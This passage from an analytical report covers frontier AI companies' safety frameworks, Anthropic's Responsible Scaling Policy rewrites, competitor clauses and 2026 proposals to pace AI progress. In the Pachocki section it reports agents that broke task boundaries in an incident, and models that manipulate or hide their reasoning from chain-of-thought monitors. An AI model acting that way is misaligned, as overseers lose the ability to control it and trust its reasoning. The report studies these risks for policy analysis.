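Most frameworks include the elements most likely to make a company give up a product, but these are less common than the other elements. Companies agree less about which dangers to prepare for. According to METR, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered biological or chemical weapons and eleven covered cyberattacks. Only six covered AI that automates AI research, the route by which many developers expect to reach superintelligence. Meta's framework at the time left it out. In terms of the four levels of convergence, the companies had moved a long way towards similar written practice but still disagreed about what the danger was.

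Amodei would see the spread of these frameworks as a race to the top, but the timing only partly supports him. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after governments had obtained a promise with a deadline, and more than half of the twelve companies announced theirs in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind support his view better because they followed Anthropic in adopting frameworks before the Seoul commitments existed. Even then, METR was promoting the idea and governments were pressing for voluntary safeguards.

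Developers now also have legal reasons to have a framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for something similar. xAI updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the California law took effect, and stated in it that the framework complies with that law (xAI, 2025). The version it issued the following June borrows terms from the European code (xAI, 2026). These updates are weak evidence that xAI supports frameworks, since a company that dislikes them would behave in much the same way.

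Words that a company copied to satisfy a government may still bind it later, because under SB 53 a company can face a fine for breaking its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The embarrassment of a public case would probably hurt more than the fine.

### Copying or conviction

As with the charge of regulatory capture, the useful evidence comes from situations in which a company that believes in its framework would act differently from one that merely copied it.

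One sign that a developer believes in its safety framework is that it sometimes delays a launch, and loses sales, because a model may have crossed a danger threshold. Suppose Halden's tests suggest this a week before a planned launch. If Halden had only copied its framework, it would tend to decide that the model had fallen just short. One such decision could be right, but it would be suspicious if Halden faced ten close calls and decided in favor of launching every time. To check for this pattern, outsiders would need the test results for all ten, including any that Halden never mentioned.

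Safety practices that the public doesn't see are also revealing, because they do little for a company's reputation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about threats, weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum said that members had shared such information, which is the kind of cooperation Sutskever predicted. But the forum did not say which companies had shared what, so outsiders can't tell whether the sharing is substantial or only occasional and minor.

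It would also help to see what companies do beyond what the rules require. A developer that adds automated AI research to its framework because its own models have begun to do that research is probably responding to evidence, rather than to a regulator, as it would probably be if it made the change when a regulator published a list. Companies' reasons for each change would help distinguish the two cases. The Seoul signatories promised to give such reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

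The most direct way to check whether a developer kept its promises would be to let an outsider examine its internal records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to establish whether they follow their own frameworks. A reviewer with access to the records could compare the date of each safety test with the date staff started using the model, and find out whether anyone had overruled the safety team. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commission such reviews.

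## How competition changed the promises

An outside reviewer can check whether a company followed its safety framework, but the company can rewrite the framework whenever it likes. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, dropping a promise to pause and giving competition as the main reason. The RSP is the best case for testing whether competition weakens safety promises, because Anthropic published its reasons and its employees argued about them in public.

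### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because models that would need them were several generations away. Anthropic also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

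The policy always allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how those circumstances changed between versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 such an emergency was no longer required. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the risk from all AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic left this change out of its list of that version's most notable changes.

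The RSP did require extra work from Anthropic. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a strong case that its models were too weak to help someone build a biological weapon, so it activated ASL-3. That meant developing classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic says it would not have developed such strong safeguards without the RSP, and that the burden was reasonable. But the RSP never made Anthropic pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had set up a prediction market on whether it ever would, and by April 2026 traders put the chance near zero.

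### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but removed several promises about future ones:

- It no longer promises to pause if it can't keep risks acceptably low.
- It no longer specifies safeguards two levels ahead of its current models.
- Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now a recommendation to the whole industry.
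- It no longer has to make a formal safety case when a model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

In the last change, Anthropic abolished the entry-level threshold at an awkward time, two weeks after its difficult judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The new threshold is AI that doubles the rate of progress, which was Anthropic's previous definition of the next higher threshold.

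In exchange, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports, due every three to six months, must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's public models and from any internal models that pose significantly more risk. The roadmap lists safety goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself, though it calls them "not hard commitments".

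Anthropic also wrote rules for decisions that depend on marginal risk, the danger its models add to what rivals' models already pose. If it considers the industry's risk high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish how its models compare with competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission.

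Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. It used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 describes Anthropic's obligations in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

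- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay until it can.
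- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It won't necessarily delay anything.

No clause requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. A close race also makes the second clause hard to trigger, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four, and Anthropic has an independent 70% chance of getting that evidence about each, it has only a 24% chance of getting it about all four. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

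Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and Anthropic now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons as AI that can replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would need.

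Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) requires the company to disclose when it has cut something from a public Risk Report, but it reduces access inside the company. All staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to the full report. Now Anthropic must show it to at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal cuts.

The same version narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, and therefore the scope of the appendix. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at that old pace. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though research is twice as fast as it would have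 been without AI. It reasons that progress may continue at a steady rate, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. This is a sensible way to define the danger, but it means the duties to delay apply in fewer cases.

### Which reasons concern competition

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite, only some of which depend on having rivals. Williams and Freund report the last reason in the table.

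| Reason for the rewrite | Would it remain if Anthropic had no rivals? |
|---|---|
| If Anthropic paused, less careful developers would set the pace | No |
| One company can't meet the highest safety requirements alone | Partly. They would be just as hard to meet, but nobody would overtake Anthropic while it worked on them |
| Governments have put competitiveness and growth ahead of AI safety | Partly. Competitiveness matters because of rivals abroad, but the wish for growth would remain |
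| Tests can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold | Mostly, though slower progress would leave more time for testing |
| Expensive consequences gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one | Yes, because a pause would still cost it sales |

The highest requirements are hard to meet. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organization, judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Even without competitors, a company would have had to choose between a very long pause and a weaker promise.

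Anthropic emphasizes the first reason most. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It weakened the promise because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind, before any rival had forced it to.

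### A broken promise or a more honest one

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the promise, but that it still broke a promise people had relied on. The old policy made an exception for emergencies in which Anthropic itself would add little to the danger. Under the new policy, he argues, Anthropic could be the first to cross a danger threshold and go ahead even if it added a lot of risk.

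Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear". He later said he had meant that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

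Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, considers that exchange a poor example but largely accepts the complaint. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company and many of its staff, himself included, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". The AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that impression helped Anthropic recruit people who worried about safety, and helped it argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas disagrees about regulation, saying the aim was to show that such commitments worked so that governments could write them into law.

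Williams and Freund also disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down the risk it was adding. They also value the Risk Reports because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

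They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. They say it could have promised minimum spending on safety, or board approval for its most capable models, without giving up much. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They wrote this in March, months before Amodei called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

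The case for honesty is convincing but incomplete. Even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep its old promise, the promise was useful because breaking it at the moment of danger would have drawn public attention. Williams and Freund accept that an admission of unacceptable risk in a report will not cause the same alarm as a pause. Chris Painter of METR worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

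### Competitor clauses at other companies

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made similar arguments a year earlier. In its February 2025 framework update, Google DeepMind (2025) called security "a collective-action problem", because one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't take them. Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) included a section on marginal risk that lets the company respond to a careless rival.

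| Framework | What a rival has to do | Decisive words | Conditions on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | "might lower its Required Safeguards" | Admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Announce the change, add no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
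| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing, because the stronger safeguards are only recommendations | "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Explain in a Risk Report how rivals affected the decision |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Offer a similarly capable model with few safeguards | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | Judge that the remaining risk is acceptable |

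As written, OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the four. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, objects that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work. A promise to keep stronger safeguards than a rival means less when the strength of either company's safeguards is hard to measure.

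In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards, and the passages on accepting risk make no exception for careless rivals. But OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the competitor clause still matters.

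Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats rivals' models as one of several factors in deciding whether a release is acceptable. The passage on rivals' models does not require the company to disclose when a rival's weak safeguards influenced its decision, or to stay ahead of that rival. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, finds that the company still relies on its own judgment with limited outside accountability. Outsiders may therefore never learn that the passage affected a decision.

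OpenAI may have borrowed the idea of an exception from Anthropic. It notes that some of its reports parallel Anthropic's October 2024 policy, so it had read the version with the wider exception. If OpenAI did borrow the idea, exceptions spread between rivals the same way as the safety practices that Amodei credits to the race to the top.

### When one company moves first

Suppose Halden, Tarn and a third company, Vesk, each have a filter that blocks 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. Vesk then releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. Halden and Tarn both have clauses like OpenAI's, so they announce that they are lowering their own filters to 60%, which is still better than Vesk's.

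Whether this adds danger depends on how attackers choose a model. The table shows the share of their requests that succeed.

| | Attackers seek out the weakest model | Attackers pick one of the three at random |
|---|---|---|
| Only Vesk has a weak filter | 50% | 17% |
| Halden and Tarn have lowered theirs | 50% | 43% |

The argument from marginal risk is correct if attackers look for the weakest model, because Halden and Tarn were then protecting nobody. If attackers instead use whichever model is at hand, the two companies have more than doubled the danger. OpenAI's wording would forbid the change in the second case, but OpenAI itself would decide which case applied.

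The argument works less well for a model that escapes its developer's control, because each careless company adds a danger of its own. Suppose Vesk's model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and Halden's and Tarn's models have a 1% chance each. If the chances are independent, the total risk is about 12%. If Halden and Tarn become as careless as Vesk, it is 27%. Google DeepMind's wording partly reflects this difference. The company considers rivals' safeguards when deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, but its test for models that could automate AI research does not mention them. OpenAI's clause covers all the dangers the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

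The wording also affects how far standards fall. If all three companies had OpenAI's clause, none could respond to Vesk by going below 50%. Under a looser test of marginal risk, Tarn might argue that a 45% filter adds little to the danger from Vesk's. Halden might then say the same about a 40% filter, because each step would look small compared with what was already on the market.

Suppose Vesk later restores its filter to 99%. Halden and Tarn could each still point to the other's weak safeguards. OpenAI's condition would push both to strengthen their filters again, because each would have to be more protective than the other. A rule that only required them to match each other would let both stay at 60%.

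The clauses differ most when a developer doesn't know how careful its rivals are, which is usually the case because developers can rarely inspect one another. OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it confirms that a rival is careless. Under its appendix, Anthropic may keep weaker safeguards unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, in which case it must match them. Two companies with Anthropic's wording could both be willing to adopt stronger safeguards and still each wait for proof about the other.

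### Less time for testing

Competition can also weaken a promise by leaving less time to carry it out, even if the wording stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI faced scrutiny over "compressed safety testing", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. To judge that complaint, outsiders would need to know how many days testers had with each model and which tests they ran.

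OpenAI's framework, published that month, gives one reason testing might take less time. The company was releasing better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers has to go through them before release. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, happen periodically or when OpenAI's safety advisers ask for them. Automation may let a company test a model just as well in fewer days. But the slow studies partly check that the automated tests measure the right thing, and they are the easiest to postpone when a release is close.

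The few exact figures Anthropic has published show no cut in testing time. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The three-day delay matters very little, but the longer interval, which could mean better tests, also allows more to change between them.

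There is better evidence that testing has fallen behind development. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models made biological weapons easier to produce, and said that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Painter concluded that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk couldn't keep up.

Competition probably contributes to that pace, but a company without rivals might also hurry to please its customers and investors. If rivals are responsible, testing should be shortest just after a competitor releases a stronger model or just before it is expected to release one. Checking this would require knowing when testers received the final version of each model and when the company released it.

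### Would the promises have weakened anyway?

Anthropic loosened its policy several times before it blamed competition. The table gives its stated reasons for some of the changes.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Stated reason | Rivals mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Testing every six months instead of every three | Frequent tests left less time for thorough ones | No |
| October 2024 | AI able to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | The abilities in question didn't call for them | No |
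| March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Unnecessary complexity | No |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers came from elsewhere | No |
| February 2026 | No promise to pause | Rivals might not pause | Yes |
| July 2026 | Fewer employees see full Risk Reports | Sensitive information in a growing company | No |

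Several of these changes may have been improvements, and a company can feel pressure from rivals without mentioning it. But the pattern fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that Anthropic relaxed requirements when they became inconvenient. For example, it narrowed the security standard in the same month that the standard first applied.

OpenAI has also loosened requirements for reasons other than competition. Fortune (2025) reported that its new framework made testing for political disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a news report, attributed the competitor clause in the same framework to pressure to release models quickly, but this was a journalist's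 interpretation of OpenAI's motives.

The documents show that all three companies' rules take rivals' behavior into account and that Anthropic publicly justified dropping its promise by pointing to competitors, but they don't prove that competition caused the change. A company that wanted to avoid an expensive pause for any other reason would probably give the same justification, because fear of being overtaken by rivals sounds more responsible than fear of losing sales.

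Thomas recalls that many Anthropic staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, more than a year before its release, so the company didn't invent the change in the two weeks after its difficult judgment about Opus 4.6. In January 2025 Anthropic had also not yet applied ASL-3 to any model, so doubts about the old approach began before the policy had placed its heaviest burdens on the company. These dates are only suggestive, because the doubts could have come from fear of rivals or from a belief that the policy was badly designed.

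Comparing companies doesn't settle the question either, because every frontier developer has rivals. The best remaining evidence would be Anthropic's internal drafts from 2025. If Anthropic called the thresholds unworkable in the early drafts and added the argument about competitors only later, the promise would probably have weakened even without competition.

Anthropic's future behavior could also help show whether competition was why it dropped its promise to pause. The appendix commits it to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't show that the risk is contained. If it releases the model anyway, fear of being overtaken can't explain the decision. If every serious rival accepts a limit that Anthropic can verify, its stated reason for dropping the promise will no longer apply, and it should be willing to restore the promise if competition was the real reason.

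## How far the developers agreed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that less careful rivals might carry on without it. By September the leaders of three rivals had publicly backed a slower pace. They may have come to agree on what makes superintelligence dangerous, or they may only have shared a growing unease about how fast AI was moving. The difference matters once they try to agree on a limit, because leaders worried about different dangers will want different limits.

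### The July statement

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to back international work on ways of controlling how fast automated AI research advances, so that industry, government and society would have the option of buying time. They did not ask anyone to slow down, so the statement was open both to people who thought a slowdown was years away and to people who thought it overdue. This may help explain how the list reached 1,171 names.

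The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". This is also the race model's argument, and the signatories are themselves taking part in the race. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in his comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

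They were more specific about the danger than the executives who signed the 2023 warning about extinction. They described a sequence in which companies automate AI research, capabilities grow much faster as a result, and people can no longer understand or control the systems. The personal comments covered a wider range of concerns. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried about people misusing new models as well as about the models' own behavior. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at the company Inherent, wanted time to understand how society changes when many people use advanced AI together.

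Several signatories were senior enough to influence their companies' plans. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta AI's Shengjia Zhao. Before September, Musk was notably absent from the industry's calls for a slowdown, as Berkowitz noted.

### Pachocki's diagnosis

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, is the fullest account of the danger from inside OpenAI. Pachocki starts from the claim that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, and the result is too complex for anyone to describe fully. They can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they can't predict everything it will do.

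Pachocki considers generalization the fundamental problem of alignment. A model has to apply the values it learns in training to situations unlike any it has seen. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do the task it was given) from value alignment (whether it acts reasonably when its goals are unclear or conflict). An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer to finish its assignment may have strong goal alignment but too little value alignment. Pachocki writes that the agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident respected a rule against manipulating people but broke other boundaries.

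Developers have two main ways to train for good values, and he finds weaknesses in both. They can reward a model for behavior that fits a written set of principles, but this works reliably only in situations that resemble the training. They can also steer the model towards the decent characters it has learned about from human writing. Intensive training on difficult goals can weaken that character, because the model learns to adapt respectable-sounding reasons to justify whatever achieves the goal.

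Since neither method is dependable, developers need to check their models' reasoning. OpenAI's main approach is chain-of-thought monitoring, reading the working notes that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the notes, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in them. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their notes with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more reasoning without writing it down.

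He concludes that voluntary slowdowns should become common until there are shared minimum safety standards for continued development, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He wants companies' safety frameworks to evolve into such standards.

Pachocki also admits that OpenAI is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He doesn't necessarily think that greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the field. This is unusually direct evidence that competition can keep a developer from acting on its worries. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher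 by March 2028, but does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement.

### The endorsements of 12 September

Six days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had earlier argued that slowing AI substantially was untenable while authoritarian countries could keep going. He said he had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He asked every frontier developer to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

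His plan has three steps. First, each company would accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if no other company did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and governments would remove the legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

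Amodei hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and to use the time to study current models, which he calls a "gold mine of insight". But in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If that lead is eight months, a slowdown by democracies alone can gain at most eight months. The rest of the year or two would depend on an agreement with China, which is probably the hardest part of the plan.

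Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication. Musk quoted it after an hour and wrote, "Dario is right." At half past twelve Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." That evening Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

The developers committed to very little in these statements. Musk did not say which of Amodei's claims was right. Altman endorsed pacing without saying how fast would be too fast, and Hassabis explicitly left the details open. Berkowitz wanted to see whether the four agreed on what oversight and "slow" meant, and then whether they followed through.

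Three of the four statements made in a day were replies to the other one, so they are not four independent judgments. The overlap between Pachocki and Amodei is better evidence that rivals have noticed the same problem. They work for competing companies with separate internal data, and both point to recursive self-improvement and to agents that ignored the limits of their task. Their accounts are not fully independent either, because Amodei links to Pachocki's essay when he describes the acceleration across the industry.

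### What each would limit

Altman has described to OpenAI's employees three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it. The proposals that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published in late November would limit different things.

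| Proposal | What it would limit | What a developer must do to go further | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, 22 November | A model's perplexity score, along with other measures | Reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | None |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | How smart AI becomes relative to people | Show at each threshold that its safeguards are good enough | None |
| Amodei, 30 November | The speed of recursive self-improvement | Wait before using a new model to improve later ones | 60 days |

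Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose three tokens follow, and the model had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Turning the fractions upside down and multiplying gives 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. The model's perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it was as unsure as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. For *N* tokens:

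perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*), with *n* = *N*

A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means a more capable model, so developers would limit capability by promising not to go below a set perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity, called cross-entropy loss, is also the average storage each token needs when the model is used to compress the text. A token takes two bits at a perplexity of 4 and one bit at a perplexity of 2. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore describes the core of modern AI as training a better compressor.

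He wants developers to compare models on this measure and base shared safety standards on it. OpenAI published its own scores as a first step, even though they show competitors more clearly where it stands. He proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, according to ifeng's *OpenAI首席科学家警告：AI最快2027年实现自我进化，奥特曼支持限制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. He did not suggest a first limit or a starting date.

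A clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than computing power is that the limit would also cover gains in efficiency. Much of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of the same computers, as a METR employee pointed out in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A company that doubled its efficiency could stay under a computing cap and still build a much stronger model, but the improvement would show up in the model's perplexity.

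Mowshowitz welcomes the data but objects to using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, so it misses what developers add later. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years, including the move to models that reason before answering. Pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more useful now. Pachocki would also combine it with other measures.

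The second objection is that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, partly because each company cuts text into tokens differently. Suppose Halden's and Tarn's models can both compress the same article to 3,000 bits. Halden's divides the article into 1,500 tokens, so it needs two bits per token and has a perplexity of 4. Tarn's divides it into 1,200 longer tokens, so it needs 2.5 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 5.7. With a floor of 5, only Halden would be in breach, although the two models predict the article equally well. Counting bits per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

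Choosing a danger threshold is harder than choosing a measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. If he is right, developers could agree to use perplexity and still have no way to tell which score is dangerous.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman defend commercial competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they want rivals to agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and they ask every other frontier developer to make the same commitment.

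They also give a reason for the limit that isn't in Pachocki's account of alignment. Even if AI were perfectly aligned, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, solving alignment would not by itself make it safe to remove the limit.

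The proposal leaves the most contentious decisions to others. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but as Constantin pointed out, Altman and Brockman don't explain where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because requiring proof of safeguards before each step could stop a developer even without a fixed ceiling, though only if someone other than the developer judged the proof.

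Amodei's second essay, published the same day, is a plan for legislation with five principles. The one that differs most from OpenAI's approach is a speed limit "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei still opposes stopping AI development. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that a halt would deny people the benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

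One form of speed limit is a compulsory wait before a company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei has called for a wait of 60 days, but that Anthropic has so far adopted only 14. The table shows how much the length of the wait matters, assuming that each model helps build the next one and that the wait comes between them.

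| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 models a year | 8 | 4 |
| 3 days | 122 models a year | 21 | 6 |

The wait has the most effect if self-improvement becomes extremely fast, which is when people would most need the time. It doesn't limit how much better each model can be than the last, so a developer that made one enormous improvement every two months would still comply.

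### Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft

Meta's position is less clear than those of the other main developers. Zhao signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk. Everyone who commented on the statement did so in a personal capacity, so their views don't bind the company. Meta later signed the White House accord, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was not among the four leaders who backed a slower pace on 12 September. The July signatures show that people near the top of Meta's research organization take the danger seriously, but not that Meta would accept a limit on its models.

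Nvidia also signed the accord, but the accord left the industry to regulate itself, so the signature is weak evidence that Nvidia wants a slower pace. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, and a slowdown that lowered spending on computers could reduce its sales even if no AI company gained on another. Microsoft made safety commitments at the White House in 2023 but is not one of the accord's six signatories. Neither company joined the September endorsements.

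### Opinion in China

Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment. No Chinese developer joined the four leaders in their endorsements, and several had also not joined the Seoul commitments or had failed to keep them. This is weak evidence of what the companies' researchers believe, but Chinese developers have shown far less public agreement than American ones.

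Some Chinese commentators rejected the American argument outright. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of an 'AI brake' scare us") replies to Pachocki and objects to describing AI as something that grows. It argues that people choose the data and the training goal and can switch the training off, so an AI that nobody can fully explain may still be controllable. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer Pachocki's main worry, because a developer can control every part of training and still not know how the model will behave in new situations.

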